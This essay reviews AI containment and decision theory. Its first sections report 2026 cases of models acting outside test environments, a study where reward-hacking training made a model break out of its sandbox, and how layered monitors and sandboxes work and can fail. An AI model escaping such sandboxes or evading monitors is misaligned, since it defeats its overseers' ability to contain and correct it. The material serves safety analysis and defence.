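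The critics of boxing were right that confinement would prove impractical. Their main argument, made by Vinge and Yudkowsky, was that an AI would outwit or persuade its guards, but people gave up confinement because they didn't want to guard a useful product. This is good evidence about how people treat AI systems, but it doesn't show whether an AI could have escaped if people had tried to confine it.

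With models openly connected to the internet, the idea of an AI escaping from a laboratory could seem quaint, even to people who worked on AI risk. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them described scoffing at the idea that an AI might leave a laboratory during an evaluation, then changing their mind after that summer's events.

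### How isolation came back

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all reported that models had acted outside their intended limits during testing (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

In Anthropic's case, someone had mistakenly left internet access open in another organisation's test environment. In the British institute's, the testers had provided access on purpose, so isolation wasn't tested. Only OpenAI's case involved an environment that its operators had sealed. Together, the cases are stronger evidence that people set up boxes carelessly than that boxes fail to contain what's in them, but OpenAI's case is some evidence for the second claim too.

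Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Its new default for cybersecurity tests is a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. The sandbox contains the programs and files that the model can use, but unlike the box in the old debate, it does not contain the model, which runs on the company's servers. The only connection allowed out of the sandbox leads to the model.

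Anthropic also asks testers to have the model attack the sandbox before they use it. The model first looks for flaws in the configuration, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally the test runs inside a second sandbox. Engineers can examine and repair a flaw that the model finds, unlike a gatekeeper's unexplained surrender in Yudkowsky's games.

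A further layer is a classifier, a program that monitors for attempts to escape. It blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Nakano and colleagues suggested tripwires in 2021, but before the summer of 2026 Anthropic monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time and generally reviewed a sample of records afterwards.

Extra layers matter because companies run these tests many thousands of times. Suppose a sandbox has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in each test. Over 20,000 tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 86%. If a monitor independently stops 99% of failures, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 2%.

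Isolation also returned through limits on access and network traffic. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, from the computer security company Sophos, describes containment as having moved from "someone else's research problem" to an everyday security concern. Engineers already knew most of these techniques and could use them without settling any question about superintelligence.

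In October Anthropic went further, suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations after it found more unintended actions in its tests and internal use (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company was also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and had briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies.

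Customers' agents stayed online. Anthropic's August rules don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, and its October suspension covers only its own evaluations. Being stricter in testing makes sense because cybersecurity testers often use models with some safeguards removed, and their tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles. But disconnecting a test is also much easier than disconnecting a product. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but neither was stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

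Anthropic also acknowledged that a sandbox does nothing about the reasons a model misbehaves. To study one possible cause, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. If flawed training makes models more likely to attack their sandboxes, fixing the training reduces how often a sandbox has to stop an attack.

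### Was the ending sound?

Nobody settled whether a box could be the only safeguard for a superintelligence. Companies connected their models because that made them more useful, and those models were far from superintelligent, so the decision isn't evidence about whether a superintelligence could escape.

No one refuted the best argument for a box that lets out only a few yes-or-no answers, which is that so few answers can carry only a little information. The companies' choices do support the old reply that hardly anyone would accept such a narrow channel. OpenAI's 2026 case also counts a little against boxing, since a superintelligence could presumably defeat any sandbox that a present model can. But an agent in a sandbox can write and run programs, which gives it much more to work with than a yes-or-no channel would, and the strictest kind of box remains untested. Boxing alone probably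 would not be enough, but people stopped discussing the question for reasons that had little to do with whether boxing would work.

The case for boxing as one layer of protection around present systems fared much better. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had argued in 2016 that careful developers would need somewhere safe to test a general AI, and companies reached the same conclusion after their own tests went wrong. Those tests are direct evidence on the original question. The evidence came late, although isolation had never disappeared completely. OpenAI's code interpreter, for example, ran offline.

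The main objection to relying on layers is that one weakness can defeat several of them, and companies have only partly answered it. Anthropic, for example, lets testers use another AI model as the monitor, but a monitor that resembles the model it watches may have the same blind spots. A simple rule that blocks all outgoing traffic doesn't have those blind spots, so there is good reason to use it alongside the monitor.

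The evidence also comes largely from cybersecurity tests. *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* says that Anthropic's models never pursued anything beyond the exercises they had been set, and sometimes tried to stop the task. Anthropic also thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but the October findings, some of which came from internal use, make that less reassuring. So there is a strong case for isolating tests, but much less evidence about how much isolation customers' agents need. It's also unclear how long the present layers will hold as models improve. Having each new model attack its own sandbox should give some warning, if the model really tries.

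## What acausal decision theory says and why alignment researchers wanted it

The fourth dispute was about how an AI should choose. An AI that maximises expected utility needs a probability for each outcome given each action, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about what "given" should mean. The different meanings lead to the same choice in most situations, but not when someone has predicted the choice or when another agent is making the same choice for the same reasons.

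### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory*, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. By the time the agent chooses, she has left and nothing can change what is in the boxes.

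Evidential decision theory treats the action as a piece of news and asks how likely each outcome is in light of it. The expected winnings are:

- *opaque box only:* 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- *both boxes:* 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It therefore recommends taking only the opaque box. It would give the same advice if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as she was right more than 50.05% of the time.

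Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. If *p* is the probability that the million is already there, taking only the opaque box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is $1,000 better whatever *p* is, so the theory recommends it. But the predictor can foresee this, so agents who follow causal decision theory usually leave with $1,000, while those who follow evidential decision theory usually leave with a million.

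Causal theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. As *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) presents their view, the predictor might as well pay people to believe that the sky is green. They also have an example in which evidential decision theory does badly. Suppose a gene makes people both chew gum and develop fatal throat abscesses, though gum itself protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. If 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene, about 81% of chewers die but only 20% of non-chewers. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against chewing gum because chewing is evidence of having the gene, even though gum lowers the risk of death for people with and without it.

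Some defenders of evidential decision theory reply that people can notice their own craving for gum, and that once they have, deciding to chew it gives them no new evidence about their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same defence leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which an agent would chew the gum and leave the $1,000. He argued that the two cases differ even by the standards of causal decision theory. An agent following that theory would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the predictor examined it, because this would cause the predictor to put the million in. It would have no reason to bind itself to avoid gum.

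### Playing against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a game between two identical, deterministic programs that can't communicate.

A causal agent playing against its copy assumes that the copy will cooperate with some fixed probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects. So does its copy, and each gets 1. But identical programs with identical inputs make the same choice, so either both get 2 or both get 1. An agent that takes this into account cooperates, even if it cares nothing about its copy.

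Many decision theorists still think that defecting is rational, because it earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does. The disagreement remains when the copy is imperfect. If the opponent makes the same choice 90% of the time, the evidential calculation values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating has the higher value on this calculation as long as the choices match more than 75% of the time.

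### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov described a stranger case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post. Omega, an honest being that predicts people reliably, has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for the $100, and you will gain nothing by paying.

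According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay. Before the coin toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Anyone who had heard about the game in advance would have wanted to commit to paying. People disagree about whether someone who never made that commitment should pay anyway.

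Evidential decision theory does well in Newcomb's problem because it counts correlations. Counting correlations doesn't help here, because an agent that has seen the coin land tails knows it won't get the $10,000. It will pay only if it gives weight to an outcome it knows didn't happen.

### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's **timeless decision theory** starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and adds points that stand for the results of abstract computations. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other, because both carry out the same calculation. Similarly, an agent and an accurate simulation of it carry out the same computation when they decide. The agent chooses the result of that computation with the best consequences, and counts what the predictor's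 simulation does among them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed **updateless decision theory** in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagined the agent as a program that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and observations, and has to return an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent somewhere inside it. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how the world would run if it answered X with Y. It then returns the output for which

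Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

is largest. The sum covers every possible history E of the world, P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if the output is Y, and U(E) is its utility. The agent doesn't begin by ruling out histories that conflict with what it has seen, which is why Dai's theory is "updateless". In counterfactual mugging, the history in which the coin landed heads still counts, so the agent pays.

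*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a later version in which the agent compares complete policies, each of which specifies an output for every possible input. The agent finds the best policy and then gives the output it specifies for the input received. This matters when copies need to act differently. Suppose one copy wakes up in a red room and another in a blue room, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own room has no reason to prefer either button, but the copies always win if they both follow the policy "left if red, right if blue".

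**Functional decision theory** is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares presented to philosophers. They write it in the same form as causal decision theory:

Causal: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

Functional: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

Here E is the expected value, V is how good the outcome is, and *x* is what the agent has observed. P is the agent's beliefs, and G is a graph of what depends on what. "Do" means setting one item in the graph and changing only what depends on it. A causal agent sets its own physical action, ACT, while a functional agent sets the output of its decision procedure, which changes both its action and any accurate prediction of that action.

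In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" makes the million 99% likely to be there, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in the evidential calculation. But the gene in the gum example doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure, so the functional agent chews the gum.

The formulas also treat an observation *x* differently. A causal agent updates its beliefs on *x* before choosing, whereas a functional agent uses *x* only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. The functional agent will therefore leave the $1,000 even if both boxes are transparent and it can see the million.

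| | Timeless | Updateless | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | An output for its present situation | A complete policy, in the later version | An output for its present input, though Yudkowsky and Soares prefer policies |
| Does it first rule out what it knows didn't happen? | Yes | No | No |
| How it finds what depends on its choice | A causal diagram with computations added | An unspecified "mathematical intuition" | A graph that someone has to supply |
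| Counterfactual mugging | No clear answer | Pay | Pay |

Abram Demski, who worked on these theories at MIRI, later described functional decision theory as an umbrella term that was vague partly by design. Critics thought it was too vague to count as a theory.

### What depends on a decision?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two calculators "subjunctive dependence". When both run the same function, both would show something different if that function had a different output. They concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of this relation, and that working out what depends on a decision in this way is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

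The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) objects that a functional agent that will in fact take one box has to ask what would happen if its decision function returned "both boxes". A function's output is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if the function returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

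Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unproved conjectures, some of which must be false. They do, but they stop once they find a contradiction, while a functional agent may need to keep reasoning after it has worked out what it will do.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) asks what makes two things run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. We could say that it computes something different, or that it does the same sums in a notation where the minus sign means the opposite. MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which interpretation is right. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm, and the theory doesn't determine how many boxes you should take.

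He adds that most predictors wouldn't run anyone's algorithm. If Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both, a predictor could do quite well just by asking people where they came from. The theory would probably treat that as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, even though the case for taking one had never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

In the comments, Demski accepted that the difficulty was grave and said it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he thought none could. A computer program that reasons about its own choices may be able to prove what it will do, and then causal and evidential theories also need an account of what would happen if it did something else. He was also willing to take both boxes when the predictor used a method as crude as asking where people came from. His point about the other theories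 is a good defence against the charge that the problem is peculiar to functional decision theory, but it doesn't supply the missing account. Without one, the formula gives definite advice only where everyone already agrees what depends on what, as with exact copies.

### Accepting a certain loss

MacAskill's best-known example, Bomb, has two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to choose the right one. She made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying she expected you to choose the right box, and you can see the bomb in the left one. No one will ever predict your behaviour again.

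Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the better option when the agent knows exactly what each one will lead to, and burning to death is worse than losing $100.

Demski replied by judging each policy from before the prediction was made. People who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there, so they keep their $100. People who would take the right box almost always pay it. Because the predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, taking the left box is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. On this view, complaining about the bomb is like making an excellent bet, losing, and then calling the bet irrational.

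Dai thought a version of MacAskill's argument did work against updateless decision theory as a theory for humans. If the simulation also sees a bomb, someone who sees one can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. A selfish person might reason that the choice only matters if they are real, and take the right box. Updateless decision theory can't represent that kind of selfishness, because its utility function covers whole histories of the world and doesn't single out anyone as "me". Dai saw little reason to build an AI with selfish values, so he didn't think this counted against using the theory for AI.

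Schwarz gives a more everyday example, in which you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a position again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

Schwarz also questions the claim that functional agents do better than causal ones. They get blackmailed less often, but among agents already being blackmailed, the causal ones do better. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do, and not on how it reaches its decisions. Schwarz sees no way to define fairness that doesn't already favour their theory. People were still arguing about this in 2026. The essay *Functional Decision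 Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* imagined a government that tortured everyone who believed the theory, and someone on LessWrong replied that a government could do this to believers in any theory.

Much of this disagreement matters less to someone designing an AI. MacAskill distinguishes the right action from the right kind of agent to be, and thinks a causal theorist can recommend becoming someone who cooperates while still calling each act of cooperation a mistake. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, similarly treats the strange recommendations as a way of cooperating with one's past self. A designer chooses what kind of agent to build before it faces any blackmailer, so both sides can agree that the designer should compare policies, even if they disagree about whether the agent is rational when it refuses to pay. The designer would still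 need to know which predictors the agent was likely to meet.

### Programs that read each other's code

Cooperation is easier to analyse if each player is a program that can read the other's code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this approach is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the programs defect against each other.

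Barasz and colleagues developed a more robust method at a MIRI workshop in 2013 and described it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). It uses programs that search for proofs about each other. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out. It states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument in steps:

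1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2, because it follows from FairBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs can have different code as long as it supports the same proof. No opponent can exploit FairBot. If an opponent is going to defect, a sound system contains no proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too and the opponent gets 1 instead of 3. No program scores more than 2 against FairBot, so neither player gains by switching programs.

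This mathematical result doesn't depend on the disputed idea of subjunctive dependence. But it requires programs whose behaviour other programs can prove things about, and neural networks are a poor fit for that.

**Acausal trade** extends the idea to agents that can't read each other's code or affect each other in any way. Each works out what the other probably wants and how it probably reasons, then provides some of what the other wants, expecting the other to do the same. Suppose two civilisations too far apart ever to make contact can each give up 1 unit of what they value to create 5 units of what the other values. If both do it, each gains 4. By acausal reasoning, giving is worthwhile for a civilisation if its decision to give raises the probability that the other gives by more than 20 percentage points, because a 20-point increase is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit, the amount it gives up.

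An agent that reasons only causally would never give anything, since its gift can't cause the other agent to give anything back. An agent that accepts acausal reasoning still has to estimate how strongly its choices correlate with those of a mind it has never observed, and decide which of countless possible partners to please. The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies avoids both problems by stipulating that the players are identical.

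### Why researchers thought alignment needed this

Researchers gave several reasons for working on these puzzles, and the reasons don't depend on one another.

*An AI might rewrite its own decision theory.* Suppose an agent that uses causal decision theory knows that it is about to be copied and will then play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. It will get a payoff of 1 if it stays as it is, and 2 if it first rewrites itself so that it and its copy cooperate. Under causal decision theory, the agent should therefore stop using causal decision theory. Safety checks done on the original agent may not apply to its replacement. According to Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky's stated aim was a theory for agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their own code.

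Soares and Fallenstein argue against leaving the problem to an AI that can improve its own decision theory, because a causal agent would repair only part of the fault. If it hasn't changed before it is copied, it won't change afterwards, because it will then regard its copy as a separate agent that it can't influence.

They apply this to blackmail. Someone who has the AI's original code threatens to release a virus that will cost the AI $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would hurt the blackmailer too, so he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI has time to make itself incapable of paying. If the original code showed that it would do so, he would leave it alone. But a causal agent thinks its choice can't affect what he infers from the original code. It expects the threat to come anyway, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million,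 so it keeps its ability to pay. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid being made incapable of paying.

This is a good argument that self-improvement won't automatically lead to a sound decision theory. But it assumes that the AI has an explicit decision theory to rewrite. The loss it describes is also a loss to the AI, and endangers people mainly if the AI controls something they depend on.

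*Confusion about decisions suggests confusion about agency.* A deterministic program will take exactly one of its available actions. To choose well, it has to consider what would happen if it took the others, but researchers couldn't say exactly what "would happen" means for an action the program won't take. Evidential decision theory has no answer if the program is certain what it will do, because probabilities conditional on an event with zero probability are undefined. A little uncertainty doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent almost always takes a bad action, and takes the best one only when cosmic rays have damaged its circuits. It will associate the best action with being damaged and may avoid it for that reason.

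Soares and Fallenstein concluded that people who can't define the best decision even in theory probably aren't ready to build systems that approximate it. They didn't think testing could replace understanding. In a 2002 experiment, a genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A more capable system could surprise its designers in more serious ways.

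On this argument, the puzzles are worth studying even if no AI ever meets Newcomb's predictor, because they reveal a gap in our understanding of what an agent is. But the argument doesn't show that the gap will cause failures in practice. MacAskill points out that nobody makes decisions by working through the calculations in any of these theories, since that would take far too long. He expects the best procedure to program into an AI to be much messier and to depend on the AI's circumstances and computing power.

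*Advanced systems might bargain with or threaten one another.* AIs could be much easier to predict than people, because others can copy them, run them and inspect their code. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI could be in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who might predict its choice with 90% accuracy. An AI known to give in would attract threats, and AIs that couldn't make credible agreements might waste resources fighting.

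Schwarz proposes the simpler remedy of changing what the agent wants. A vengeful causal agent will refuse to pay a blackmailer because it would rather see him suffer, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it. Something like this may explain pride and sympathy in people. The objection is strong because the remedy gets many of the benefits without a new theory of rationality. But alignment researchers already found it hard to give an AI the right values, and Schwarz's remedy would require designers to add just enough vengefulness for threats they can't foresee. Better bargaining among AIs also isn't always good for people, since AIs with bad goals could use the same methods to cooperate against us.

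### Dai's second thoughts

The theory eventually appeared in a leading philosophy journal, in Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). But Dai, who had started the updateless version, wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented the work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. He wrote that decision theory had gone from one major open problem to "a whole bunch more", and he was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track. He then softened his criticism of MIRI, recalling that he had seen drafts of its papers without objecting and that the theory had seemed to solve several problems at once in the early days.

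Dai listed seven open problems. Some had come up in the earlier criticism, such as what to do about selfish values and how to define what would happen if a program returned a different output. He also asked how people, who can't read their own source code, can work out which other decisions correlate with theirs. Another problem was commitment races, in which each agent has a reason to commit to a tough bargaining position before the others do, and perhaps before it has thought carefully.

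In one of his puzzles, 90% of a population are updateless agents and 10% are causal agents. Nobody can tell which is which, and they play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. If the updateless agents all cooperate, they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 they would get if everyone defected. The causal agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A causal agent in this population has no reason to become updateless, which weakens the argument that causal agents would want to rewrite themselves.

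A commenter thought this was no special problem for the theory, because an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe that its choices match theirs. This explains why the causal agents win, but the commenter was in effect conceding Dai's point that which theory is better depends on which other agents are present. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, disagreed with Dai more broadly. She thought later mathematical work had supported the intuition behind updateless decision theory, though not any of the old attempts to write it down, and that her own unfinished research could deal with all seven problems. During the exchange she found and corrected mistakes in some of her claims about that research. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

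## How decision theory lost its place in alignment research

When Dai listed his open problems in 2023, few alignment researchers were still working on them. Ten years earlier, MIRI had just made this kind of mathematical research its main work, and hardly anyone else was working on alignment.

### One topic among several

In their 2014 research agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein divided alignment into three tasks: designing agents that reliably pursue whatever goals their designers choose, making those agents tolerate their designers' mistakes, and working out how to specify good goals. Decision theory belonged to the first task, along with the related problems of how an agent can model a world that contains it, assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't proved, and trust a successor smarter than itself.

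In 2016 other MIRI researchers wrote a second research agenda, for systems more like the machine learning of the time. Decision theory was not among its eight topics, which included limiting side effects and overseeing an AI that knows more than its overseers. So MIRI was already spreading its effort before language models became important.

Demski and Scott Garrabrant presented the older agenda to a wider audience in "Embedded Agency", published in 2018. It contrasts AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which exchanges signals with the world from outside, with real agents, which are small parts of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* lists the four areas where being part of the world causes problems: decision making, world modelling, delegating to other agents, and keeping an agent's own parts aligned.

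One example from decision theory research involves no predictors or copies. An agent can take $5 or $10, and it looks for proofs about what would follow from each choice. Suppose it first finds a proof that if it takes the $10, it will end up with nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof contains no error, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, and the agent did not take the $10. Researchers used Löb's theorem to show that some simple designs would find such a proof and take the $5. This was the strongest argument for the research, because it showed that nobody could fully specify good reasoning even for a trivial choice.

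### Why MIRI stopped

In 2020, Soares wrote that MIRI's research push had "largely failed". He was referring to the engineering-heavy programme of 2017, much of which MIRI had kept private, not to decision theory. MIRI's leaders said that none of its other ongoing research looked promising enough to concentrate on, though they thought it was worth funding. They kept supporting Agent Foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

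That support ended in 2024. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated the Agent Foundations research team" as part of its turn to policy and public communication. By then he had been out of work for a little over a month, and discussions about the decision had taken up much of his research time that year.

People might have given up this research because it was wrong, because it was too slow, or because language models had made other work more urgent. MIRI mostly said it was too slow, writing in its end-of-year update that progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). MIRI was judging alignment research as a whole, and said it would continue to support some of it.

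Language models contributed by making AGI seem closer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made them think that world-destroying AI might need few further advances. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers forecast how long AGI would take to arrive, and the median was nine years and the mean 14.6. Ten years of Agent Foundations had left so many problems open that few people would expect another nine to be enough. The new models had also made the public and politicians more willing to listen, so campaigning looked more useful.

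The *Update* doesn't describe decision theory as a mistake. One MIRI employee later gave the personal opinion that the Agent Foundations team had clearly succeeded and that its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Outsiders were more doubtful. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it expressed strong reservations about MIRI's technical research.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. A dissenting note in the *Update* argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with Agent Foundations could help produce theory for safety standards. Yudkowsky and Soares held the more radical view that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, and should first find ways to make people more intelligent. If they are right, the problems may be as important as MIRI once believed, but today's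 researchers shouldn't be the ones to attempt them.

### How much work remained

Annual surveys of alignment research give a rough idea of how much of this work remained. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed MIRI Agent Foundations in its "graveyard" of inactive projects, though it noted that some of the people continued elsewhere. Two other mathematical programmes continued with very little money. Kosoy's research on learning agents had the equivalent of three full-time people and $123,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023–24. A project to formalise ideas such as agency had two people and $60,000. Over the same period, Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI safely even if it is hostile, had about $6.4 million and nine people on that work.

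Decision theory also survived in research on cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent disastrous conflicts involving AI, had about 15 staff in 2023, and the 2024 survey estimated 10 to 50. FOCAL, a university laboratory that applies game theory to AI, had seven staff in 2023, and the survey estimated 1 to 10. These ranges are too wide to show whether either group grew or shrank. FOCAL acknowledged that its plan was "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

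Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* makes it easier to compare decision theory with the rest of the field:

| Area | Publications listed | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking down a network's activity into recognisable concepts ("sparse coding") | 44 | 50–100 |
| Testing what models can do | 34 | More than 100 |
| Theory for aligning several AIs | 12 | 10 |
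| Tools for aligning several AIs | 12 | 10–15 |
| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate |
| Kosoy's learning theory | 6 | 3 |
| Agents that keep their goals when they modify themselves | 4 | 1–10 |

The ten publications on agent foundations include a paper on switching AIs off and a report on a fellowship, so fewer than ten were about decision theory, but some relevant papers appear under other headings. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they would have missed private work of the kind MIRI had done. Even so, these errors are very unlikely to hide a programme as large as the two at the top of the table.

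Some of the old research continued under a new name. *AI in 2025* has a large new category for work that treats the interaction of many agents as the main problem. Arb Research contrasts this work with older research on "idealized decision-theory and individual agents". One paper in the category continues the work on FairBot by studying programs that simulate each other before deciding whether to cooperate. Demski also continued his research, and the survey lists his writing on how an agent can trust its successors.

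### Did anyone answer the original questions?

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 21% towards taking one. In 2020 the figures were 39% and 31%. Among those who took a side, support for taking both boxes fell from about 60% to about 56%, but the two surveys covered somewhat different groups, so the change may not mean much. Specialists in decision theory favoured both boxes more strongly in 2009, by about 61% to 26%.

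Philosophers who favor taking one box don't necessarily accept MIRI's theories, since evidential decision theory also recommends it. A majority for either answer wouldn't show that it is right. But the figures show that philosophers had not solved the problem, so alignment researchers must have moved on for some other reason.

Philosophers were still clarifying Newcomb's problem in 2026, more than fifty years after Nozick first wrote about it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) repeats his observation that there are two apparently valid ways to reason about the boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) tries to specify what makes a situation a Newcomb problem, and only briefly considers cases where an AI makes the choice.

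Kosoy's approach, known as infra-Bayesianism, has moved closer to experiments. An ordinary agent assigns one probability to each possibility, but an infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of probability distributions and choose the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. Suppose one action yields 10 if a hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, while another always yields 4. An agent that gives the hypothesis a probability of 50% takes the first action, because its expected value is 5, while an infra-Bayesian agent that can't rule out a probability of zero takes the second, because the first action's worst expected value is 0.

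*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that causal and evidential theories both misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. Its main result is that infra-Bayesian agents are more robust in the worst case than classical reinforcement learning agents. This is good evidence that the old research can lead to working programs, but it doesn't settle which choice is rational. These agents are designed to do well in the worst case, and people can still disagree about whether to judge agents by that standard.

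### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Language models made it possible to study how actual AI systems reason about these problems. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a collection of questions about Newcomb-like situations, including some in which an AI deals with a similar AI. Some questions test ability, for example by asking what a particular theory recommends, and all decision theorists accept the same answers to them. Others test attitudes on matters where theorists disagree.

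The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and other companies both kinds of question. The models' attitudes differed considerably, but each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the ability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory.

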